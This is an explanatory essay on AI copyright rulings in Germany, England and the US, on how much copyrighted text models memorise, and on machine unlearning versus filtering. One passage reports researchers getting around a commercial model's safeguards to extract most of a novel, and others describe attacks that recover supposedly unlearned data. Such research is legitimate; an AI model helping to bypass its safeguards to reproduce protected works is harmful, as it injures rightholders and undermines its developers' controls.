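GEMA, a German society that licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The songs included Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", according to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling Of The Munich Regional Court (GEMA V OpenAI)*. The models at issue, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, gave users almost the exact lyrics when asked for them.

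OpenAI argued that its models contain no lyrics, only what they have learned from the training data as a whole. On 11 November 2025 the Munich court held that the models did contain the lyrics and that this was legally a copy. As CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains, the court considered it irrelevant that the models store the lyrics as probability values.

EU law allows people to copy works for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of works to find information such as patterns and trends, unless the rightholder has reserved this use. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court applied this exception to the copies a developer makes when preparing training data, but not to the copies that training leaves in the model.

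The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* reports that the court also found OpenAI negligent and refused it a six-month grace period. GEMA lost on one claim, that ChatGPT violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. That claim was about falsity, and winning on copyright did not help GEMA with it.

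OpenAI's appeal to the Higher Regional Court in Munich was still undecided on 19 August 2026, when Simmons & Simmons published *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

### Six melodies in Suno

GEMA's second case concerned music. GEMA sued Suno, an American company whose program turns a written request into a finished recording, over "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Rasputin", "Daddy Cool", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". Suno accepted that it had trained on all six. It had taken the recordings from YouTube by bypassing a technical barrier against downloading.

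GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno's program each song's lyrics, title and genre, but nothing about its melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered the same request 4 times for "Mambo No. 5", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and 176 times for "Atemlos", and submitted one result for each song. Suno said GEMA had provoked the similarities. The court replied that repeating a request does not steer a model, because every attempt starts from the same parameters and probabilities. Lyrics do not determine a tune either, since a composer can set the same words as a slow ballad or a fast dance song.

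The court concluded from the resemblance that the model had memorised the songs. It ruled out chance because the matching passages were long and complex, and it refused Suno's request for an expert report. The inference is plausible, but a simple control would have strengthened it, such as giving the program the lyrics of songs it had never trained on and checking how often it produced something like the real tune. This matters because pop melodies follow conventions, and GEMA needed only a recognisable resemblance in the best of as many as 176 results. Suno could have proposed such a comparison, but according to the court it offered no plausible alternative explanation.

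Suno also argued that its parameters hold only statistical patterns and are far too few to store all its training data. The court thought the limited capacity irrelevant, because GEMA claimed only that six songs were stored. Storing them as statistical patterns could still count as copying, because EU law gives authors the exclusive right to copy a work by any means and in any form. MP3 files permanently discard parts of the sound that people can hardly hear, and some JPEG files scatter the information about a picture throughout the file, but both are copies. So it did not matter that no single parameter corresponds to a bar of "Rasputin", provided that the parameters together let the model produce a recognisable version. It also would not matter if only an expert with full access to the parameters could extract the song.

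The comparison with an MP3 file is imperfect, because a player produces the same song every time and Suno's program may need many attempts. The court answered that randomness enters only after the network has calculated its probabilities, and that the calculation itself always gives the same result for the same input. But GEMA's claim failed under the specific right German law gives authors over making works available at a time of the user's choosing, because someone who may need 176 attempts cannot choose the time. The court instead upheld the claim under a more general right of communication to the public.

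The court found that the text and data mining exception did not apply, for two reasons. The exception covers copies used to analyse works, and a song that stays in the finished model is no longer used for analysis. It also requires lawful access, which Suno did not have. The court added that if developers cannot yet prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the opposing view that a model assembles its output from context-dependent probabilities and does not embody any work.

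The court issued an injunction against each of the four acts. The right-hand column shows how Suno could comply without a licence.

| Act | What the court forbade | What would comply |
|---|---|---|
| Copying for training | Copying the songs in the United States to train a music model | Training on other recordings |
| Holding the songs in the parameters | Storing them this way in Germany | Taking the models off German servers, or changing them so that the songs cannot be recovered |
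| Offering the model | Offering people in Germany a model that contains the songs | Withdrawing it from Germany, or changing it in the same way |
| Producing close copies | Copying the songs in altered form and communicating them to the public | The same change, or a filter that reliably catches such copies |

Moving the parameters to a server abroad would therefore not be enough if people in Germany could still use the model. A filter would satisfy only the last order. But the court did not demand exact unlearning. It counts patterns and correlations as information, so a changed model could retain what it had learned from the six songs about disco in general, but not enough for anyone to recover "Daddy Cool".

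Suno faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, or its managers face up to six months in detention. The court also declared Suno liable for damages, without setting a sum, and ordered it to disclose its revenue from four of the songs. *GEMA v Suno*, an August 2026 commentary by the law firm Bristows, notes that the judgment was not final and that Suno could still appeal. In the meantime, GEMA could enforce each injunction provisionally by putting up €150,000 as security.

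The order about training in the United States is the most unusual part of the ruling. The court took jurisdiction under a rule for collecting societies that, according to Bristows, publishers and record labels cannot use, so a songwriter who sued alone might not get such an order. The court then applied American law itself. GEMA may find it hard to check from Munich what Suno does in American data centres.

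### The English ruling on Stable Diffusion

A week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London had seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom and abandoned its claims about both training and outputs.

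That left a claim of *secondary infringement*, which Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* describes as aimed at people who deal in infringing goods later in the supply chain, such as importers. Getty had to show that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an intangible thing such as a model can count as an article under this law. But she held that it is an infringing copy only if it has at some point contained a copy. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) reports that, on the evidence, Stable Diffusion's parameters never contained one.

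The two courts disagree less than the results suggest. In Munich, GEMA presented outputs in which the judges recognised particular songs. In London, Getty had dropped its claims about outputs. Its remaining argument was that a model is an infringing copy if the developer had to copy photographs to make it, even if the model retains nothing of them (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*). Smith rejected that argument. The Munich court did not have to consider it because the judges found that the model contained the songs. Neither court held that every trained model is a copy of its training data, and Smith did not decide that a model that reproduces particular photographs is lawful.

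The Munich judges and Smith differ on how to describe what training leaves in a model. The judges in Munich treated the ability to regenerate a work as a way of storing it. Smith treated the parameters as the product of learned patterns, and did not have to decide what would follow if those patterns were enough to regenerate a photograph.

In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" (Popple and Acton, 2026). Chambers and Partners' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026 with Getty appeal* quotes her view that no court had considered the point before. Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending. If Getty wins, English law could become stricter than the Munich rulings, because a model might then be an infringing copy due to how its developer made it. In that case, removing memorised photographs would not help, and the developer would have to retrain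 the model or take a licence.

The EU's highest court is also considering memorisation, in a case that the Hungarian publisher Like Company brought against Google over its Gemini models. In August 2026, Bristows expected one of the court's advocates general, who advise its judges, to give an opinion in September. The final ruling will bind the German courts on what counts as a copy under EU law.

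### How much of a book a model can hold

With an open model, researchers can measure memorisation directly, because they can read the probability it assigns to every token. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues did this for dozens of books and 17 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). For each passage, they calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 50 tokens exactly as the author wrote them. If that probability is above one half, the model must on average give each correct token a probability of at least about 98.6%, because $0.986^{50}\approx0.5$. A model that had only learned to write like the author would give the passage a far lower probability.

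Most models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, passed the threshold of one half for passages that make up 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. For an older Llama model of similar size, the figure was 4.4%. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, Llama 3.1 70B reached only 0.13%. One likely reason for the difference between the two books is that the web contains many copies of Harry Potter and many quotations from it.

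Commercial developers do not publish these probabilities, so outsiders have to judge by what the models write. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues measured how much of the same Harry Potter novel four commercial models would reproduce in long, nearly word-for-word passages.

| Model | Share of the novel |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
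| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The researchers had to get around Claude's safeguards, but not Gemini's or Grok's. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, so its low figure does not show that its parameters lack the rest of the book. All four models are now out of date, and Harry Potter is close to the worst case. Still, the results make it hard to claim that language models never contain the works they learned from. They also make it hard to say how much a model memorises, because the amount ranges from almost nothing to nearly half a book for the same model.

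For music, the Munich court relied on a 2025 study by Roh, Novack and colleagues, which found that Suno's model was especially prone to reproducing known songs. Like Ahmed and colleagues, they judged this from the model's output. Generated music is never identical to a recording, so they combined automatic scores for melody, rhythm and harmony with the judgement of human listeners.

### Fair use in the United States

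American law allows some copying without permission as *fair use*. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

In the same week of June 2025, two federal judges in California applied this to books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that it was fair use for Anthropic to train Claude on books and to scan printed books it had bought, but not to download millions of pirated copies and keep them in a permanent library. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria also found that training Llama was fair use, but mainly because the authors had brought no real evidence of harm to their market. Their expert, using prompts designed to extract text from their books, could get no more than 50 words and punctuation marks out of Llama.

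That finding is compatible with the 42% for Harry Potter, because the lead plaintiff wrote *Sandman Slim*, which Llama has hardly memorised, and J. K. Rowling was not a party. Alsup said the case would have been different if users had seen infringing outputs, and Chhabria distinguished Llama from a model designed to create works much like those it was trained on. The Munich court used both remarks to explain why it reached the opposite result when it applied American law to Suno. It reasoned that Suno's outputs competed with the originals and that, with 2.2 million visitors in a month, this would matter even if only one request in 176 produced a close copy.

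In an earlier decision, in February 2025, a federal court in Delaware rejected a fair use defence from the developer Ross Intelligence, which had used the publisher Thomson Reuters's summaries of legal rulings to build a competing research tool. The tool did not generate text, and its users never saw the summaries, but Ross's use of them to compete with the publisher counted against the company.

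Anthropic still faced a trial over its pirated library, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. The settlement covered about 480,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each. Anthropic had to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, along with copies made from them, but it did not have to destroy or retrain any model. The agreement did not license future training, and authors kept their claims over any infringing outputs.

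Leaving the models alone made sense, since Alsup had found the training lawful and the pirated files unlawful. But section 503 of the Copyright Act lets American judges go further. As part of a final judgment, they can order the destruction of infringing copies and of the moulds, master tapes and "other articles" that could be used to reproduce them. A model that can recite most of a novel might fall under either description. In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times asked for the destruction of models that incorporate its articles. However, a court "may" order destruction under section 503 but doesn't have to, so a judge could refuse if the loss to the model's users would be out of proportion to the harm.

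### Paying, filtering, retraining or destroying

Damages compensate for past copying but do not permit future copying. The Munich court refused to limit GEMA to damages, partly because nobody could predict how often Suno's program would reproduce the songs. German law lets some infringers pay compensation instead of obeying an injunction, but only if they were not at fault, and the court found Suno at least negligent.

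Sometimes the parties agree on a filter. In January 2025 Anthropic agreed with several music publishers, who had sued it over song lyrics, to keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics and to apply them to new models. Two months later the judge refused to forbid training on the lyrics while the case continued. A working filter may be enough if a rightholder worries only that people will read the lyrics for free, but on the Munich court's reasoning it still leaves an unlawful copy on the server.

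Retraining without the work removes that copy if the developer finds every version. Suno said that its training data can include several versions of a song, and deleting the original "Forever Young" does little if cover versions remain. Approximate unlearning takes less computation and might be enough, because the court asks only whether anyone can recover the song. But Suno would have to show that nobody can, even with access to the parameters, and researchers often recover text that a model had supposedly unlearned.

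Destroying the model, as the FTC has required in some privacy cases, would be hard to justify for six songs among millions of recordings, but easier if the developer had used only pirated recordings.

Rightholders usually want AI companies to take a licence. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* presents the Suno judgment as establishing that AI companies must pay licence fees, and the court pointed out that Suno could avoid the injunction by taking a licence. About a week before the judgment, GEMA began offering AI developers a licensed collection of about 178,000 sound files. A licence lets the developer keep the work in the model, reproduce it if the terms allow, and continue training on it.

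A settlement can also lead to a new model. Suno settled with the record company Warner Music in November 2025, and Warner announced that Suno would release models trained on licensed music in 2026 and then retire its existing ones. Licences usually expire after a fixed term, and the developer may then have to choose again between renewal and removal.

It can also be unclear who has to agree. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued both Warner and Universal Music, which had made a similar deal with Suno's competitor Udio. According to Bristows, the union alleges that the labels neither paid nor informed the musicians who had played on the recordings. If the union is right, the labels held only some of the rights needed to license the recordings.

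### Why a licence cannot cure a falsehood

A licence settles a copyright complaint because the rightholder can permit the use, even after it has happened. But a licence does not make the fraud accusations against Dorian true, and it can make his position worse. If a developer licenses a newspaper's archive that contains the accusations, the newspaper can no longer object when the model quotes them, and more people will read them.

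Similarly, if the landlord's model in Lviv had learned from a licensed database of rental records to mark down displaced tenants, those tenants could still complain of discrimination, because the database's owner can waive only its own claims.

### When a model imitates an artist's style

Many artists object to the imitation of their style, which copyright mostly allows. Greg Rutkowski, a Polish illustrator known for dragons and battle scenes, found in 2022 that his name had become one of the most popular words in requests to image generators. MIT Technology Review reported that users had typed it about 93,000 times on one system. The pictures imitated his style without copying any of his paintings, and he worried that they would bury his own work in search results.

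A company used Rutkowski's paintings without his consent to build something that customers could choose over him. Even someone who thinks nobody can own a style may find that unfair. His worry about search results is a separate complaint, because it concerns people mistaking the generated pictures for his, and accurate labels would help with that.

The usual reply is that artists have always learned by imitating one another. If the law protected styles, the first painter to use a new style could stop everyone else from using it, and large studios would probably acquire the rights and use them against independent artists. Alsup argued similarly in *Bartz*, comparing the authors' fear of competition to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria rejected the comparison two days later, writing that teaching children is nothing like building a product with which one person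 can produce countless competing works in very little time.

Chhabria thought that a flood of similar works might count against fair use even if none contained copied material, because readers could buy them instead of the originals. The authors lost on this point for lack of evidence. His theory is the closest American copyright law has come to addressing the artists' complaint, but it would give them a claim over the copying of their works for training, not over their style.

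The reply about imitation seems right as an objection to owning a style, but it is a weaker answer to artists who only want a developer to ask before it trains on their pictures, or to stop selling imitations under their names. Removal would also be a poor remedy for these artists. A style is latent information, which the model can also learn from an artist's many imitators, so Rutkowski's style could remain in the model even if every picture he painted were deleted. Developers can refuse requests that name a living artist, as OpenAI decided to do for its image generator in 2025, but users can still get something close by describing the dragons, the light and the brushwork instead of naming him.

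## Is it enough that the model no longer says it?

An image generator that refuses requests for "Greg Rutkowski" still has parameters shaped by his paintings, and a chatbot that declines to discuss Ines's health may still have learned about it from her forum post. Many people will be satisfied with the refusal, because only the picture or the answer troubled them. Others want the developer to change the model itself, either because they expect the information to come out again or because they think the developer should not have it at all. A better filter helps only with the first of these concerns.

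### Three modes of forgetting

Aslam and colleagues distinguish three modes of forgetting:

1. never having known something, or forgetting it so exactly that nothing remains
2. having known it and forgotten it imperfectly
3. knowing it but not acting on it

A model has never known a document if its developer left it out of training or retrained without it. Approximate unlearning produces imperfect forgetting. Filters, system prompts and trained refusals leave a model knowing something without acting on it, which Aslam and colleagues consider the weakest mode. They relate it to people's responsibility for how they use what they know. If you overhear a colleague's diagnosis, you cannot unhear it, so all anyone can ask is that you keep quiet, whereas a developer can also retrain the model without the information or try to make it forget.

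A method that stops a model from using knowledge can be mistaken for one that removes it. In *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) leave all of a language model's parameters unchanged and attach small networks to its last few layers. At each token, these networks multiply the outputs of selected neurons, the model's individual units, by a number between 0 and 1. In tests with invented authors, this number averaged 0.01 to 0.06 when the text concerned an author the model was supposed to forget, which practically switched the neurons off, and 0.79 to 0.85 when it did not. On a benchmark about real celebrities, questions designed to get around the unlearning recovered very little, with a score of 0.052 compared with 0.250 for the best competing method. Prenkaj and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is "gone, not merely harder to reach". But every parameter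 that encoded the knowledge still does, so the method very effectively stops the model from using the knowledge without removing it.

### A state that keeps files on its citizens

Aslam and colleagues defend the demand for removal with an analogy. If a state has collected detailed information about its citizens' whereabouts, they may object however convincingly it promises never to use or share the information, because the state should not have it at all. Similarly, someone could insist on removing information from a model even if the developer could guarantee that it would never resurface.

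Such files are objectionable for several reasons. An official can look up a name and read where that person was on Tuesday. A new government can break the old one's promise, so people may stay away from certain meetings even while the state keeps its word. The state also wronged its citizens by tracking them, before anyone opened a file.

You often can't look up a name in a model. Prenkaj and colleagues write that a language model "stores nothing at a given address", because what it learned from a sentence is spread over billions of parameters. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023) wrote in *Machine Unlearning: its nature, scope, and importance for a "delete culture"* that ChatGPT "has learnt from the data, but does not hold the data". If Ines's post only made a model slightly better at predicting sentences about side effects, nobody can use the model to find out about her.

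Memorised text is different, because people can consult a model that can recite most of a novel, even though the novel is scattered over the parameters. A model that reliably gives Ines's address when someone types her name works like a file on her. Much personal information can probably be consulted only partly, because a model may produce it only sometimes and mixed with wrong guesses. The analogy therefore supports removal to the extent that someone could consult the model about a person with the filters off.

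The worry about broken promises also applies to models. A developer, or a company that buys it, can drop a filter or rewrite a system prompt in minutes. If the information has been removed from the model, neither can restore it that way, which is a reason to prefer removal even if the current filter never fails.

The analogy fits the training dataset better than the model. If a developer has kept the documents it trained on, they are ordinary files that an employee can search for a name. Someone who objects to being on file should first ask for deletion from the dataset, since that takes much less work than changing the model. Deleting the information from either doesn't undo the wrong of having collected it, though compensation may partly make up for that wrong.

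### Deleting and blocking

Floridi distinguishes between *deleting* information, which makes it unavailable, and *blocking* it, which leaves it available but makes it inaccessible in some or all circumstances. After the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data, Britain's data protection regulator required the company to delete the data it held. In the *Google Spain* case, Google only had to block links. People in the EU could still reach them through a VPN, a service that can make a computer appear to be in another country.

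Blocking information takes less work than deleting it from the model, and a company can block it in one country and not in another. A block is also easy to reverse, which is useful when it was a mistake, like ChatGPT's block on the name "David Mayer", but bad for someone who needs the information gone for good.

Floridi hoped that machine unlearning would one day let a court order a chatbot's developer to make information unavailable, and imagined a "right to be unlearnt". On this view, it would be better if ChatGPT contained no information about Costeja González's financial troubles. This goes further than the court did, although Floridi also complains that researchers often misread the right to be forgotten as a right to have information deleted. Costeja González objected to what people found when they searched for his name, so blocking ChatGPT from giving out the information would, if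 it worked, give him everything he won in court.

### Drawing Mickey Mouse without Disney's pictures

A model may keep producing the output even after its developer removes the data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on certain conditions. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but they include people's own photographs in which he appears, for instance from Disney World. When someone asks the model for "Mickey Mouse", it can draw a figure that a court might find substantially similar to Disney's.

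CommonCanvas has never known Disney's own pictures, so it already meets the strictest standard of forgetting for them. Whether removal stops an output depends on how much the output depended on the removed data. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, describe a measure of this, the *memorisation score*. For a training example $x$ with the answer $y$, it compares models $f$ trained with and without the example:

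$$\text{mem}(x)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x)=y]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{x\})}[f(x)=y]$$

The same subtraction works for a group of documents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model repeats the fraud accusations against Dorian in 80% of its answers about him if its developer trained it on the forum posts, and in 1% otherwise. The difference is 0.79, so removing the posts would almost stop the model from repeating the accusations. If an image model draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse 95% of the time with Disney's pictures in its training data and 85% without them, the difference is only 0.10.

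Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the removal of particular examples' influence "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept. In their example, a developer removes the influence of one star and two circles from a model that has learned to recognise shapes. The model no longer recognises the star, but it still recognises the circles because the remaining data contain several others. Dorian's posts are like the star, whereas Disney's pictures are like the circles because other pictures, such as tourists' photographs, also show Mickey Mouse. To make a model lose Mickey Mouse altogether, the developer would have to aim for a model trained without any picture of him, and in practice it may be impossible to list them all.

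Removing a whole concept also does more damage. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer who wants to prevent drawings too similar to Mickey Mouse may have to make the model unlearn other cartoon mice, which infringe nobody's rights. Parodies of Mickey may also be lawful, but no unlearning method can distinguish them from unlawful copies. Methods that train a model to refuse have similar side effects, as Pang and colleagues found in their celebrity tests.

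A filter can be more selective, but, as with Spider-Man, it has to recognise what it blocks. When the material is private, this can place a heavy burden on the person who complains. Bogen and colleagues recall that Facebook once asked people to upload the intimate pictures they did not want spread, so that it could find and remove copies. A company can reduce the problem by storing only a digital fingerprint of each picture, a short code from which nobody can reconstruct the original. A fingerprint can identify a particular photograph, but not a character whom anyone can draw in a new pose.

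Users can also put back information that a developer has removed, for example by pasting a deleted article into the conversation, and the model can then reason about it as if it had never been deleted. No change to a model can control what people do with an answer that looks harmless.

### What remains after approximate unlearning

Many tests of unlearning look only at a model's answers. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such tests can miss. The researchers trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave practically the same outputs, even for Korean text, so that it appeared to have forgotten Korean. But when they tested how easily each model could learn Korean, the bilingual one was much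 faster. A third model, which started from random parameters and learned only by imitating the English-only one, was about as slow as the model it imitated.

Other studies have found weaker kinds of traces. In the experiments by Brimhall and colleagues on small image classifiers, an examiner could tell unlearned models from retrained ones more than 60% of the time for every size of forget set, compared with 50% for guessing. When the forget set was a whole category of pictures, the examiner was always right. This shows that the two kinds of model differ, but not that anyone could recover the pictures. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, studied language models whose unlearning looked successful by the usual measures. For all the major methods they tested, it was still possible to tell from the models' internal states whether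 a text belonged to the forget set. Models with more of these traces also tended to be more vulnerable to known attacks. Knowing that a text was in the forget set reveals much less than reading it, but can still expose someone, as with the epilepsy clinic's records.

Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and information can appear there too. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore counts unlearning as successful only if the forget set (the data to be unlearned) no longer influences either the reasoning or the final answer. According to *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), larger models do not systematically retain more of the content they were meant to forget, and they remain more useful after unlearning.

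Lee and colleagues also found a way to make forgetting last. They first suppress the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, which gives the parameters $\theta_s$. They then damage these parameters by mixing in random noise $N$:

$$\theta'=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_s+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise, and $\alpha$ sets how far the parameters move from the suppressed model ($\alpha = 0$) towards pure noise ($\alpha = 1$). Finally, they repair the damaged model by training it to imitate the suppressed one. This restores the abilities that the suppressed model still shows, but the unwanted ability is much harder to regain than before.

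At its strongest setting, the method made the unwanted ability as hard to regain as it was for a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It took 60 to 80% of the computation of retraining, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data instead of searching all of it. The experiments used small models and artificial tasks, and they aimed to remove a whole ability, such as multiplication, rather than one person's record.

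### Does the cost of retraining excuse a developer?

The usual defence of suppression is that retraining costs too much. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters. If that makes removal impossible, developers seem to have an excuse, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible (*ought implies can*).

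Floridi accepts that the law cannot demand the impossible, as do Aslam and colleagues, but they apply this principle differently. Floridi thinks the law can demand a solution only if it is feasible. Aslam and colleagues require only that it be possible in principle, as retraining is for any developer. Their reading of the principle seems right, because something expensive is still possible. The cost still matters, but a regulator should weigh it against the seriousness of the wrong. Retraining a large model to correct one wrong date of birth would be absurd, but it might be reasonable if the developer took a million medical files.

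Floridi also observes that a demand to do something differently can amount to a demand to stop, as when Italy's regulator suspended ChatGPT. A developer who cannot remove someone's data from a model can still withdraw the model. So the principle that no one is obliged to do what they cannot do does not by itself permit a developer to carry on as before.

The methods also differ greatly in how long they take. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) reports that retraining an image classifier on a standard collection of small photographs took 701 seconds on average, compared with 60 seconds for the paper's own unlearning method and 7.8 for the fastest alternative. The timings are rough, but a developer who can retrain in twelve minutes has no good reason not to. For the largest language models, unlearning would save far more time at the same ratios.

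A developer may retrain a model to address one complaint but not another, as Stability AI did with its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The company had trained version 1.5 on LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images that included explicit ones, and on artists' work used without their consent. For version 2.0, it removed explicit images and trained from scratch. According to Aslam and colleagues, the artists wanted their works removed too, but Stability AI kept them, as its founder, Emad Mostaque, confirmed. Because the company was already training a new model, it could have left out the artists' works without another training run, though it would have had to find them. Aslam and colleagues suggest that it may have kept them to preserve the model's quality or to please its users. The company later let artists opt out of the training data for version 3.0, which meant they had to request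 removal themselves.

Version 2.0 was nevertheless worse at copying artists, according to the headline of a Verge article that Aslam and colleagues cite. So the artists got some of the suppression they might have wanted, but not the removal they had asked for. An image generator costs much less to train than a leading language model, so the case does not prove that every developer can afford to retrain, but it does show that a developer who regularly trains new models can respond to complaints in the next one. The cost of retraining can justify making people wait for that model, but it is a poor reason for never removing anything.

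When users found that the programming assistant Copilot reproduced public code, GitHub and its owner Microsoft chose a cheaper remedy than retraining the underlying model. They added a filter to block exact matches with known public code. The model kept what it had learned, and such a filter can miss a copy that differs only in its variable names.

Developers can also make removal easier by planning for it. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a language model made of separate modules, each trained by a data owner on their own dataset. Taking out a module is guaranteed to remove its data completely. This would suit a newspaper that licensed its archive for a few years, but it would not help Ines if her post were in the public data used to train the shared part of the model.

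*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) instead trains a model to look up facts about people and things in an external database, so that its parameters need not encode them. *Co-LMLM* (2026) extends this from the kind of facts found in Wikipedia to general web text. A developer can delete an entry from such a database, but the parameters may still encode some of the knowledge. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) proposes to check this by separately measuring what a model gets from its parameters and from the database after a deletion.

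A developer who has ignored all such designs is partly to blame if removal later turns out to be unaffordable, just as someone who gambles away the money for a debt still owes it. The blame is greater for models trained since 2018, when the GDPR's right to erasure took effect. Aslam and colleagues complain that researchers keep working on fixes for problems that have already occurred and say little about preventing them. They want developers to state which mode of forgetting they have chosen and, if it isn't the strongest, to explain why the cost outweighs the complaint. Floridi worries that cheap unlearning could make matters worse, because developers might train on everything first and remove material only if somebody objects.

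Bogen and colleagues expect less of the technology and want judges and regulators to ask for reasonable best efforts. A company that had removed the specific data and suppressed related outputs would not face a massive fine if its model still produced something similar. This seems fair for latent information, which nobody knows how to remove precisely. It is too lenient if the company could have left a clearly identified document out of the training data for its next model and didn't.

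### Where suppression is enough

When the problem is that the information is false, as in Dorian's case, it matters little whether traces of it remain in the parameters, as long as the model answers correctly however users word the question. If the correction keeps failing, removing the information would probably work for him, because so few documents mention the accusations.

Suppressing what a model says about a group is a poor remedy for discrimination and can hide the problem. A landlord's model that never mentions displacement may still rate displaced tenants lower, so the remedy is to stop the model from using the fact that a tenant was displaced.

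For privacy, whether a filter is enough depends on what the person objects to. A reliable filter is enough for someone who, like Costeja González, objects only to what others find under his name, but not for Ines if she objects to the training itself. Her case for removal is strongest if people could use the model as a file on her once the filter was gone. If her post had only a faint influence on the model, it seems reasonable for the developer to leave the removal until it trains the next one.

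With copyright, the answer depends on the country. Under the Munich court's reasoning, an unlawful copy in the parameters remains unlawful even if a filter keeps it out of the output. If a court accepts the training as fair use and objects only to close copies in the output, a filter that catches them may be enough. Dangerous instructions call for a stricter standard, because a single failure could do great harm.

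All of this assumes the developer runs the model on its own computers. If the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can run the model without the developer's filters, and Bogen and colleagues point out that companies using such a model have to install their own. The developer then has to rely on changes to the parameters, and approximate unlearning often leaves traces of the information in them. For an open model, it is therefore much safer to keep private addresses and dangerous instructions out of the training data. Retraining after publication helps only people who switch to the new version. Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 still circulate, for example, and they retain everything the model learned from the explicit pictures that Stability AI removed from the training data for version 2.0.

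## When do reasons for removal conflict with each other or with reasons to keep the information?

A developer who can remove information may still have good reasons to hesitate. Deleting some people's data can make a model less accurate or less fair for others, and the public may have a claim to information that one person wants forgotten.

### When one group leaves more often than others

Researchers who test unlearning usually pick the data to be forgotten at random. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) point out that real requests depend on what people want, what they know and whom they talk to. In *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025) cite research in which wealthier and better educated people were more likely to ask for deletion. If many members of one group have their data deleted, the model has fewer examples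 to learn from about the rest of that group.

Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, were among the first to work on this problem. They used simple statistical models for tasks such as predicting whether a defendant would commit another crime, and measured the unfairness between two racial groups, $a$ and $b$, as

$$\frac12\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}\Big|\Pr(h=1\mid a,y)-\Pr(h=1\mid b,y)\Big|$$

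Here $h=1$ means that the model predicts a new crime, and $y$ records whether the person committed one. Suppose the model wrongly flags 30% of the people in group $a$ who committed no new crime and 20% of those in group $b$. Among people who did commit one, it correctly flags 64% in group $a$ and 60% in group $b$. The unfairness is the average of the two gaps between the groups, 10 and 4 percentage points, which is 7 points.

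A developer can train a model with a penalty for such differences. Because the penalty compares people in pairs, each person's record is tied to many others, and the unlearning methods of the time could not remove its effect. Oesterling and colleagues derived a single corrective step that accounts for the pairs, and the corrected model stayed close to a fair model retrained without the deleted records. They also described a feedback loop in which a model gets worse for a group after some of its members leave, giving more of them a reason to leave.

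Some early experiments found no harm. Oesterling and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning made predictions on an income dataset fairer, even when they deleted only minority records. In *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023), deleting half of one group's data caused no significant loss of performance.

Later studies of images found clearer effects. De Min and colleagues trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs, then removed half of the pictures of African Americans in their twenties and retrained it. Accuracy on new pictures of that group fell from 71.2% to 58.7%. Overall accuracy fell only from 57.2% to 56.5%, so a developer who checked only that figure would hardly have noticed the harm. Deletion harms small groups most. In a collection of celebrity photographs, blond men made up 0.8% of the pictures, and deleting 90% of those pictures lowered the model's accuracy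 on blond men by about 20 points. Deleting the same share of pictures of women who were not blonde, the largest group, did little harm.

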